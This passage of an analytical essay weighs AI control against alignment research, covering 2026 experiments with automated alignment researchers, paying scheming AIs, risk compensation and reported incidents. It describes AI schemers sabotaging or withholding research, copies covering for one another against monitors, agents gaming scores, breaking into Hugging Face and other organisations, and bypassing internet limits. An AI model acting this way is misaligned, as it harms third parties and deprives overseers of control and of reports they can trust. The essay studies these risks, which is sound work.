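Two experiments published in 2026 tested AIs at opposite ends of Carlsmith's range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents problems where success could be scored. The problems covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

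For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the misbehaviour out of a small language model. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret from them. The researchers banned methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

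For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the method with the highest score also improved the model on the secret benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced misbehaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But they did not eliminate the problems. In tests on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

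Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The participants had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the participants could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The results do show how cheaply AIs can search for methods, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with the $150 an hour paid to participants.

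Another test came closer to what advocates of control hope for. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. By this measure, a weaker AI had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the audit covered only the same ten kinds of misbehaviour, so it could not show whether the two versions were equally safe in other ways.

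People had already done some of the hardest work by deciding which kinds of misbehaviour mattered and building good ways to measure them. These measures had a large effect on the outcome. When agents worked towards one benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

### What happened with open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The questions were how well people can control the characters that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model is working with data unlike its training data. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing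 power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing systems. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

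AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

This research was bad, but it was not the most dangerous kind of slop, because the experts could tell it was bad. Although the agents had poor judgement, they do not seem to have misrepresented their results, and they dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. The experts were unusually well prepared to judge the work because they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will be that well prepared when an AI proposes a way to align a superintelligence.

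The experiment covered only two research questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so it cannot establish a general success rate. Later models may also do better. Still, the two experiments fit Carlsmith's ordering well. In mid-2026, AIs could improve a measure of alignment that people gave them, but struggled to decide what to investigate and what their results meant. That supports Greenblatt's claim that people can already delegate some useful work to AIs. It gives less support to his hope of reaching trustworthy successors this way, because somebody must also judge whether the successors deserve trust.

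### Why this says little about schemers

Neither experiment tested AIs that wanted alignment research to fail. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 methods that their agents tried and confirmed it in 39. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents were all built on Claude Opus 4.8, and copies of a scheming model might cover for one another.

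A schemer might do excellent work on whatever people could measure, to earn their trust, and sabotage only the conceptual work. It might also hold back its best ideas. Chen and colleagues could tell that the agents' methods beat the human proposals, but not whether the agents could have found something better. Similarly, a poor paper could come from an AI that was incapable of good research or from one that withheld it. Incapacity is the more likely explanation for what Kirgis and colleagues saw, since models from two companies failed in similar ways, but the papers alone were not enough to rule out withholding.

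Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite this danger. The first AIs good enough to do this research may not be schemers, which he finds plausible if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If they would scheme by default, people may be able to detect or prevent it. Failing that, people could try to get good research from scheming AIs while blocking their attempts to escape or do other harm.

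This last option, using schemers to do alignment research, needs control most. Carlsmith thinks the idea should scare people, and he would first look for another plan. If people did try it, he would want them to use schemers only briefly, mainly on empirical work that others could check thoroughly, and with the aim of learning how to rule out scheming in later AIs. On this view, control can support alignment research even in the worst case, but only a limited part of it.

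Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could in turn help improve control by searching for better methods, using benchmarks that measure how well safeguards detect sabotage. Their agents handled this kind of measurable problem well, but people would have to be wary of letting an AI that might be scheming design its own safeguards.

### Whether it is wrong to make AIs do the work

Even if people could get good alignment research from an AI that would refuse to do it given the choice, they might wrong the AI by making it work. Carlsmith raised this worry in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He thought the AIs he was discussing might well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and he was uncomfortable that he had written as if people could treat them in any way that was useful. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes the chance that some AIs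 will be moral patients in the near future as "realistic, non-negligible", and recommends that companies prepare for it.

The philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare may be in tension. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), their concern is that many practices recommended for safety would be ethically troubling if AIs had interests. Many safety tests, for example, deceive a model about its situation. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier work on AI welfare also counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting an AI's behaviour could harm it, and that protecting AI welfare partly conflicts with safety.

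The objection also applies to alignment research. Training an AI to have different motives modifies it, and an AI that works willingly may do so only because people chose what it wants. Control still raises a particular consent problem, because it is meant to work on AIs that do not share their developers' aims. One critic of control feared that a vast system for extracting work from unwilling AIs would be a moral horror, and would accept it only if it was likely to save the world. A defender of control replied that the safeguards he had in mind did little to an AI except frustrate its wish to take over. He agreed it would be bad if AIs did not want to work even for the payment people could offer, but did not think control made the situation much worse. Whether it does depends on whether the company would have run the AIs without control, as does control's effect on the AI race.

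Preventing a takeover does not necessarily put human interests ahead of those of AIs. As reported in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. The AIs that seized power might care little about the others. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, one respondent suggested that property and contract rights could benefit AIs and also make people safer, but doubted that people would make sacrifices to grant AIs rights unless people also benefited.

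How people treat AIs could affect control even if AIs have no moral status. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that any states in an AI that work like welfare will influence its behaviour. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility that an AI would protect another AI from surveillance or shutdown if it regarded them as harmful. This would be a serious problem if its job was to monitor the other AI, but the paper notes that nobody has yet shown a link between this view of harm and protective behaviour in current models.

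### Paying AIs to cooperate

Some control researchers want to offer misaligned AIs something in return for their cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario set in March 2028, in which an AI company has automated software engineering and cannot tell whether its current model is scheming. In *Linkpost*, Shlegeris (writing as Buck, 2025) argued that an AI strong enough to take over has little reason to accept a deal, but a weaker schemer may have no better option.

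Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a payment at 10, and gets nothing if it tries to take over and fails. With a 2% chance of success, an attempt is worth 2 to the AI, so it should prefer the deal if it thinks people are more than 20% likely to pay. If the chance of success were 50%, an attempt would be worth 50, and even a guaranteed payment would be far too small. Control makes deals more attractive by lowering the AI's chance of success. It also weakens the AI's bargaining position, so a deal that the AI accepts may still be unfair.

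A deal with an AI could help alignment research by giving people a known schemer to study. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one participant suggested paying an AI something for admitting that it was misaligned and more for evidence that would convince sceptics. Paying more for evidence matters because an AI that was not scheming might otherwise confess for the money. The participant also thought researchers could treat acceptance of a deal as a sign of scheming and look for training methods that made acceptance less common, though this would be difficult in practice.

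Another comment on *Making deals with early schemers* concerned schemers whose wants are limited, so that each further gain matters less to them. People could satisfy such an AI with a tiny share of the resources that humanity might eventually control, but an AI that always wanted more would be much harder to satisfy.

The AI would also have to believe the offer. A company that regularly stages false situations to test its models gives them good reason to suspect that a deal is another test. One suggestion was to let the AI consider the offer in private, so that it would not expose itself by thinking about it. But the company would then lose some of the monitoring that control relies on. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, because these do not require an AI to trust a promise about the distant future.

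Trials with current models could show whether they understand such offers and how the wording affects their answers, but not what a capable schemer would accept, unless one of the models was one. Even if both sides honoured a deal, people could not buy every kind of help this way. They could pay an AI to reveal a hidden copy of itself, because they could confirm that the copy existed. If they paid for a theory of how to align superintelligence, they would still have to work out whether the theory was any good.

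## Whether safeguards make developers less careful

A developer may use a dangerous AI because it underestimates the danger or because it feels pressure to go ahead anyway. Critics of control suspect that safeguards make both problems more likely. In their view, people who see attacks being stopped come to think misalignment is more or less solved, and safeguards give a developer a respectable reason to deploy a model it knows may be misaligned.

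The two problems need different remedies. Better measurements could correct a complacent company's false belief, but a company that uses control as a licence to take more risk may already understand that risk and accept it.

### How safeguards could breed complacency

One critic of the safety teams inside AI companies argued that their work makes a company look much safer but only makes it slightly safer, so even good work could be harmful overall. An opponent accepted the reasoning but doubted the premise, partly because control might turn out to be useful. The critic's argument applies to all of these teams' work, so it gives no particular reason to prefer alignment to control.

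Another reader, torn about control, called it a stopgap that could either buy time to solve the real problem or hide the problem until it was too late. Someone replied that the same was true of alignment research. The reader agreed about most current alignment research, which mainly makes today's models behave well, but thought much of it was probably also making progress on the real problem.

A safeguard that usually works could still leave a company worse off if the company overestimates it. Suppose a company will accept a 1% risk of catastrophe from a new model. Without safeguards, it can use only a model with at most a 1% chance of being misaligned. It then adds safeguards that it believes would fail 5% of the time against a misaligned model, so it accepts a model with a 20% chance of misalignment. If the safeguards would really fail 20% of the time, the risk is 4%, four times what the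 company would have accepted without them.

For a company that always uses up its full allowance of risk, the general rule is:

actual risk = accepted risk × (actual failure rate of control ÷ believed failure rate)

Redwood Research corrects a measured failure rate of just under 1% to between 5% and 20%. A company that trusted the uncorrected rate would therefore run at least five to twenty times the risk it meant to accept. If it corrected for the likely error, it would reject more of the doubtful models and stay close to its limit.

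Redwood had noticed similar overconfidence among machine-learning researchers new to the idea that powerful AIs might take over. They often offered control as a reason for optimism without considering that the AIs might collude or work to defeat the safeguards. Greenblatt worried about the same mistake inside companies, writing in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* that he was "pretty scared" of a company whose staff confused control with alignment and did not grasp how much vigilance control requires.

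People may also get used to alarms. Shlegeris described to Wiblin a company where staff receive an automatic message whenever the AI tries to escape. The first message causes a panic. The company learns from each attempt, so it catches later ones more reliably, and eventually the messages arrive all the time. Wiblin joked that by then he would feel "so comfortable and relieved". The staff might be right to feel safer if the attempts they catch are a fair sample of all attempts, but they cannot tell from the messages how many others went unnoticed.

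A party game at ControlConf gave a small example of people failing to stay alert. Each player had secret tasks and also earned points for reporting other players' suspicious behaviour. According to Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, most players lost interest as the evening went on, and one of the leading players completed ten tasks without being caught. The journalist also asked several people there whether researchers who talk to AI models for dozens of hours a week become fond of them and take ambiguous warning signs less seriously, and the usual answer was "yeah, probably".

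None of this measures how complacent AI companies are, and working on control can also make people less confident in it. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, a researcher who had worked through a detailed argument for the safety of a controlled AI called many of his earlier views on control's reliability naive. The details showed him ways control might be harder, and add less safety, than he had expected. He thought the exercise would give other researchers a more realistic view too.

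How much effort a company puts into control also matters. Shlegeris distinguished a low-effort version, in which one team reviews records of what the AIs have done, from a more thorough version that changes how the AIs work and probably makes them somewhat less useful. He was optimistic that companies would adopt at least a mediocre version. Either version lets a company announce that it has a control team, so the low-effort one may improve the company's reputation nearly as much as the thorough one while providing much less protection.

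### Safeguards as a licence to deploy

A journalist at Transformer saw a "potentially dark guiding assumption" behind AI control, namely that companies will deploy ever more capable models whether or not they are aligned. Critics fear that working from this assumption will help make it true. If researchers spend years preparing for companies to run models that may be scheming, running such models may come to seem normal.

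This worry applies most directly to research on what to do with a model known to be scheming, because a company that already has a plan for using such a model has one less reason to shut it down. Redwood Research has asked whether people should do research in advance specifically for cases where developers can't or won't shut the model down.

The most common reply to the worry that safeguards make developers less careful is that companies would deploy the model anyway. The strength of this reply depends on how likely they are to do so. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and safeguards would fail 20% of the time. Deploying the model with safeguards carries a 10% risk. Deploying it without them carries a 50% risk, but in that case the company might decide not to deploy it at all. Safeguards therefore reduce the overall risk only if the company would have been more than 20%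 likely to deploy the model without them.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk if the chance that the company would have deployed the AI without them is greater than the chance that they fail. The chance that the AI is misaligned cancels out. On Redwood's corrected figures, safeguards would increase risk overall only if the company were at least 80% to 95% likely to hold the AI back without them. Shlegeris expects companies to be much less cautious than that.

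The comparison becomes less favourable to safeguards as AIs become more capable. If safeguards would fail against a later model 60% of the time, they reduce risk only if the company was more than 60% likely to deploy it without them. A company that has spent two years using safeguards to run models it doesn't fully trust may find it hard to stop when the safeguards are no longer good enough. The 60% calculation also leaves out that holding a model back carries some risk if a more careless competitor is close behind.

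Another reply is that a company looking for an excuse can find an easier one than control. One critic thought control was somewhat overhyped, partly because the idea suited the interests of AI companies. A defender answered that a company interested only in power would not find control attractive, because it is a clear request that could be very burdensome to meet. Such a company would rather say that its model looks aligned because testers tried to make it misbehave and failed. The defender compared control to asking companies to protect their models from theft by China, which is also inconvenient for them.

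That is convincing when the test results are good. But a company whose model has repeatedly failed alignment tests can no longer say that the model looks aligned, so control may be its best remaining excuse for deploying it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that, in this situation, a company under extreme pressure might reasonably deploy a misaligned model under control alone. The licence argument is therefore strongest in the case that makes control's proponents least comfortable.

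Some people are suspicious of the licence argument because control does harm only if somebody else responds to it badly. In a discussion of a similar argument, one participant thought this made an important difference, since research that makes AI more capable builds the dangerous thing directly. Another replied that a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The likelihood of each step matters more than the number of steps, but both sides mostly rely on intuition to estimate it.

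Shlegeris used to think it would be really hard to make AIs safe once they could replace AI researchers. By 2025 he thought about 40 measures, none of which seemed that hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or appetite to adopt. The opening talk at *ControlConf 2026* raised a similar possibility, that progress depends less on finding new safety techniques than on companies' willingness to give up some capability for safety. If that is right, control did not make companies careless, because they were already careless before they had good safeguards.

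### Whether clear tests make recklessness easier to call out

Defenders of control also hope that safeguards will make companies easier to hold to account. If companies committed to a standard of control that outsiders could check, as Redwood suggested, it would be fairly clear when one was about to break it by building an AI it could not control. An agreed standard could also ease the pressure to race, since each company would have less reason to expect its competitors to cut corners.

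Greenblatt hoped that third parties would enforce safety cases, so that a company's vigilance would not depend on its staff's good sense. The researcher who sketched a control safety case similarly wrote that researchers need to know when to "shout from the rooftops". They could use a test with a clear threshold to decide.

A threshold does not settle how much risk is acceptable. One defender of control thought that companies using quite dangerous models could keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% by very carefully applying ordinary precautions, most of them control measures. He thought getting below 1% would probably take something stronger. His opponent thought governments should help decide what level was acceptable and should require positive evidence of safety. A company could pass a well-designed control evaluation with a 4% risk of catastrophe and call that success, though few members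 of the public would agree.

Companies also have to be willing to make such commitments, and Shlegeris had come to doubt that they would be. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, he wrote that about half of control research should still assume a very capable and coherent schemer, but that he was less enthusiastic about this than a year earlier because he now expected less of companies. This assumption is most useful to a company that has to convince a sceptical outsider.

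Outsiders need access too. At ControlConf, Tanya Verma of the company Tinfoil argued that internal controls are not enough and proposed secure hardware that would let a third party audit a company's AIs without seeing its confidential work. Without such an arrangement, outsiders may be unable to interpret the test, even if it is clear to the company that runs it.

Redwood thought political pressure could get companies to spend on control or to delay building uncontrollable AI, and that delay would be somewhat harder to get, "but not much harder". Campaigners with limited influence may therefore get less delay if they ask for control, which would be a form of crowding out even if no company became more careless.

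### What risk compensation would look like

Both claims predict risk compensation, but developers would have to become much less careful to cancel the whole benefit of safeguards. If safeguards that fail a quarter of the time cut a company's risk from 20% to 5%, the company would have to accept models with an 80% chance of misalignment to bring its risk back to 20%. If it accepted a 40% chance, its risk would be 10%, and it would lose only a third of the reduction.

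Evidence of risk compensation would have to show that companies accepted weaker alignment *because* their safeguards had improved. Competition or commercial pressure might have lowered alignment standards anyway, so a fair test would have to estimate what those standards would have been without the better safeguards.

One could get such an estimate by comparing two companies. Suppose company A improves its monitoring, and over the next year the rate of serious misbehaviour it tolerates in new models rises from 2% to 4%. Company B does not improve its monitoring, and its rate rises from 2% to 3.5%. If the companies faced similar pressures, only half a percentage point of A's increase is plausibly due to the better monitoring. Nobody has published a comparison like this. Companies would have to measure misbehaviour in the same way and disclose the results that made them hold a model back.

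A smaller example comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its "auto mode", an AI model decides whether each action is allowed, so the user no longer has to approve every command. Replacing human attention with an automated safeguard looks like risk compensation, but whether it reduces safety depends on how careful users were before. If they had been approving every request without reading it, the automated check could be safer.

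### Lessons from car safety

Economists have argued about risk compensation in driving for half a century. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) examined the safety equipment that the US government had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without it, but Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses and other offsetting effects had cancelled virtually the whole benefit. His time-series data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

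Later research on seat belts did not find such a large offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on seat belt use across the United States and found that wearing seat belts reduced total road deaths, although by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belts make people drive more carelessly. A safeguard can therefore save fewer lives than predicted for reasons other than risk compensation.

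The pedestrians in Peltzman's study are the most useful part of the comparison. When a driver feels safer and speeds up, the driver arrives sooner, but pedestrians bear part of the danger. An AI company that deploys a doubtful model likewise earns the revenue and passes most of the risk to everyone else, so it has more reason than a typical driver to use up the margin its safeguards provide.

Driving is a poor guide in other ways. Millions of drivers make separate decisions, and enough people die on the roads that researchers can measure whether a law has worked. Only a few companies decide how to use advanced AI, and they watch one another closely. The catastrophe that matters most has not happened, so if safeguards gave these companies false confidence, researchers could not learn this in time from a rising death toll.

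### Lessons from solar geoengineering

As a remedy, solar geoengineering resembles control more closely. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This would treat a symptom of climate change without removing the cause, so people would have to keep doing it for as long as the cause remained. Critics have long feared that even researching it would weaken support for cutting emissions.

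Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, an experiment with more than 650 people. Participants who learned about the particle method did more to reduce emissions than those who did not. The data suggested that they saw the method as a threat, so hearing about it made climate change seem more serious.

News about control could affect the public in the same way. A reader who learns that Google DeepMind treats its own AIs as potential rogue employees may well become more worried about AI. But the people in the experiment had no product to sell, so a better test of the licence argument would involve executives whose company could earn billions if they accepted the remedy as sufficient.

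An experiment with assigned roles comes a little closer. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to other measures. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected the others to stop, so they avoided geoengineering, and everybody did worse.

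This suggests that fear of risk compensation can do harm. Someone who opposed control only because companies might relax could end up with companies that are just as relaxed and have no safeguards. But the game had no equivalent of a company that profits from moving first, and its remedy helped. Neither climate study tested what people do when a remedy seems to work for years and then fails against a harder problem, as control's proponents expect control to do.

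### Two decisions that seem to support the worry

People could read several decisions from 2026 as risk compensation. In July, after incidents, OpenAI restored internal use of a long-horizon model (one designed to work on its own for long stretches) with additional monitoring.

This fits the licence argument well. The company had evidence of a problem with the model's behaviour and treated better safeguards as a reason to use it again. One commenter on control research had imagined much the same sequence, in which a company catches its model trying to escape, panics for several months, retrains it as best it can, adds restrictions and outside checks, and puts it back to work, perhaps more than once. The commenter pointed out that such a company still depends on alignment, because its safeguards will keep detecting misalignment unless it can eventually train an aligned model.

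But the licence argument also requires that OpenAI would have kept the model out of use without better monitoring, and the sequence of events can't establish that. The company might have restored the model with the old safeguards, in which case the added monitoring only reduced risk. The restored model also ran under stricter conditions than it had before the incidents.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the dangers of more capable models. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published plans and regular reports about risk.

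Dropping the pledge weakened Anthropic's commitments, but it is poor evidence that safeguards cause carelessness. A company that had grown complacent about its safeguards would have expected to meet the pledge's condition, so it would have had little reason to drop it. The reported reason is competition, which supports Shlegeris's view that companies under pressure will go ahead with or without good control. The decision also weakens the defence based on clear tests, because Anthropic was able to withdraw a public commitment of the kind that is supposed to expose recklessness.

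Anthropic still paused some of its work after the change. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a statement of 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Under the pressure of events, a company may do more or less than its policy requires.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

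A case from September seems to count against the worry that safeguards make developers less careful. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI already monitored its agents and had strengthened its controls over the summer. It still treated a poor alignment result as a reason to hold the model back, when it could have used those safeguards to justify a release. Its standard for the behaviour of a released model had apparently not fallen so far that it would accept any failure as long as the model was monitored.

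This case also calls for caution. A single refusal shows that safeguards do not always override alignment results, but it does not show how often they do. The decision concerned a public release, and control researchers worry at least as much about what AIs do inside the company. It also came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. A company might choose differently in a year with fewer incidents, or if a competitor were about to release a better model.

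### Safety cases that combine both layers

OpenAI also proposed safety cases that would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. This could protect against both complacency and the licence problem, because the company would have to explain how each layer contributes to safety instead of citing monitoring alone. How well it protects depends largely on whether strength in one layer can make up for weakness in another.

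Suppose a company has to show that the risk of catastrophe is no more than 1%. It estimates that a model has a 40% chance of being misaligned, that containment would fail 25% of the time, and that monitoring would miss 10% of the attacks that got past containment. Multiplying these gives 1%, so the company may deploy the model despite the 40% chance that it is misaligned. A safety case of this kind would officially permit risk compensation, because the company could use stronger safeguards to justify accepting a higher chance of misalignment.

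If the rules also cap the chance of misalignment at 10%, however good the other layers are, the estimated risk is 0.25%. The extra margin helps if one of the estimates turns out to be wrong. For example, monitoring adds nothing if any attack that defeats containment would also fool the monitors. The risk is then 10% without the cap and 2.5% with it.

| | Only the total risk matters | Alignment must also meet its own minimum |
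|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 40% | 10% |
| Estimated risk | 1% | 0.25% |
| Risk if monitoring fails whenever containment does | 10% | 2.5% |

Nobody can reliably measure the chance of scheming, so a company could meet a minimum standard for alignment on paper by choosing a favourable estimate. It could at least commit in advance to how it will respond to specific test results, for example by not releasing a model that oversteps its authority in testing, whatever its safeguards. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed from such a rule.

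### Whether the Hugging Face breach brought a stronger response

Events in 2026 also allow a rough test of Kulveit's argument that public incidents bring a stronger response than those a company contains. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

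In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. This was a serious breach by AIs acting together, but it was less alarming than scheming would have been, because METR's account does not describe an attempt to gain lasting power.

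On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, and a US senator opened an investigation into the breach. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

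The breach may not account for all of this. In the same weeks, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which would have been a reason to slow down even if nothing had gone wrong at Hugging Face. Amodei also wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, a concern that goes well beyond one incident. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies at the end of September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure could not have prompted it.

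A fairer test would compare the breach with an equally serious incident that stayed private. The closest candidate is a set of break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face made its own breach public. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April. If Anthropic had known about the break-ins since the spring, the delay would suggest that it did little about them until a public scandal made silence harder. If it found them only because the scandal led it to check its records, then a visible incident at one company would have led to the discovery of hidden ones at another.

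In a smaller incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and then said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to this incident, but the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

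If the first account is right, an incident that did little harm outside the company led to a broader pause than the earlier attack on Hugging Face. That counts against a simple version of Kulveit's argument, in which companies don't take seriously the incidents they catch themselves. It fits better with the idea that a public incident makes a company take the next private one more seriously. Public incidents and good monitoring would then complement each other, because the company needs monitoring to notice the private incident and the memory of the public one to act on it.

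Governments did less than people who hope for warning shots might have expected. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed calls for restrictions, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that companies did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

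The companies' pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after METR published its findings and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the breach. The breach did not lead to the long halt that critics of control sometimes assume a frightening public incident would cause. A worse incident might, but waiting for one would be more dangerous.

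When OpenAI paused training again in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The pause shows that the company would stop when it thought its safeguards were inadequate. But the condition for resuming is closer to what critics fear. If "additional safeguards" means mainly better containment and monitoring, OpenAI could meet the condition without learning anything new about whether its models are aligned.

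## How researchers and money are divided between the two

Control research could set alignment back by taking researchers and money that alignment would otherwise have had, even if it made no company less careful. The harm would depend partly on whether progress in control makes alignment work more or less valuable, and two simple models of AI risk lead to opposite conclusions about that.

### Two models, opposite answers

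In the layered formula, halving a 20% chance of misalignment lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points if control fails 25% of the time. If control fails only 10% of the time, the same alignment result lowers the risk by one point, so better control has reduced its value by 60%. Progress on alignment reduces the value of control in the same way, which makes the two substitutes.

Control and alignment are complements in the two-stage model, where people must survive early AI and then superintelligence. A reader of Wentworth's essay illustrated this model with invented numbers, putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% from early AI and 99% from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 9 in 1,000. The reader supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5%, and that spending a billion on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.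 Doing both, which the reader did not calculate, would raise the chance of survival to 0.95 × 0.02, or 19 in 1,000.

| Extra spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| None | 9 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion on control | 9.5 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion on alignment | 18 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion on each | 19 in 1,000 |

On its own, the control money adds 0.5 chances in 1,000. It adds 1 in 1,000 once the alignment money has doubled the chance of surviving superintelligence. The control money also raises what the alignment money adds, from 9 in 1,000 to 9.5 in 1,000.

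Someone with limited money who accepts these numbers should agree with Wentworth and fund alignment first, although the reader offered them as an argument against Wentworth and concluded that people should spend billions on both fields. Two fields can be complements without deserving equal shares, and here a billion dollars for alignment does 18 times as much good as a billion for control. The reader assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival at either stage. For superintelligence, doubling odds of 1 to 99 nearly doubles the chance of survival, while for early AI, doubling odds of 9 to 1 raises it only from 90% to about 95%. If every further doubling cost the same, alignment would remain the better use of money for about the first ten billion dollars, by which time superintelligence would be roughly as safe as early AI already was.

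The 18-fold advantage comes mostly from extreme pessimism about superintelligence. If the risk at the second stage is 30% instead of 99%, the advantage of alignment money under the same method falls to about threefold.

The model also treats the two stages as independent, which Shlegeris disputes. Suppose the billion for control also kept AIs from sabotaging alignment research, and so raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to 1.5%. The overall chance of survival would then be about 14 in 1,000, and the control money would have raised it by roughly ten times as much as it would if the stages were independent. Nobody could measure this half-point change in advance, yet it would add far more to the value of control than halving the early risk does directly.

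The models reach different conclusions because they define "alignment" differently. In the layered formula it means aligning the same AI that the safeguards apply to, while in the two-stage model it means aligning the superintelligence that comes later. Both models can be right. For example, if early AIs have a 20% chance of being misaligned and control fails 25% of the time, people have a 95% chance of getting through the first stage. Cutting control's failure rate to 10% raises this to 98%. That makes halving misalignment in early AIs 60% less valuable, but makes any gain in the chance of surviving superintelligence about 3% more valuable.

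On these figures, control is a strong substitute for the alignment work that Harris favours, on the next few generations of AI, and a weak complement to the work that Wentworth favours, on superintelligence. Someone who became confident in control would have a good reason to leave near-term alignment, and research on superintelligence might be the best alternative.

### How much people would give to control

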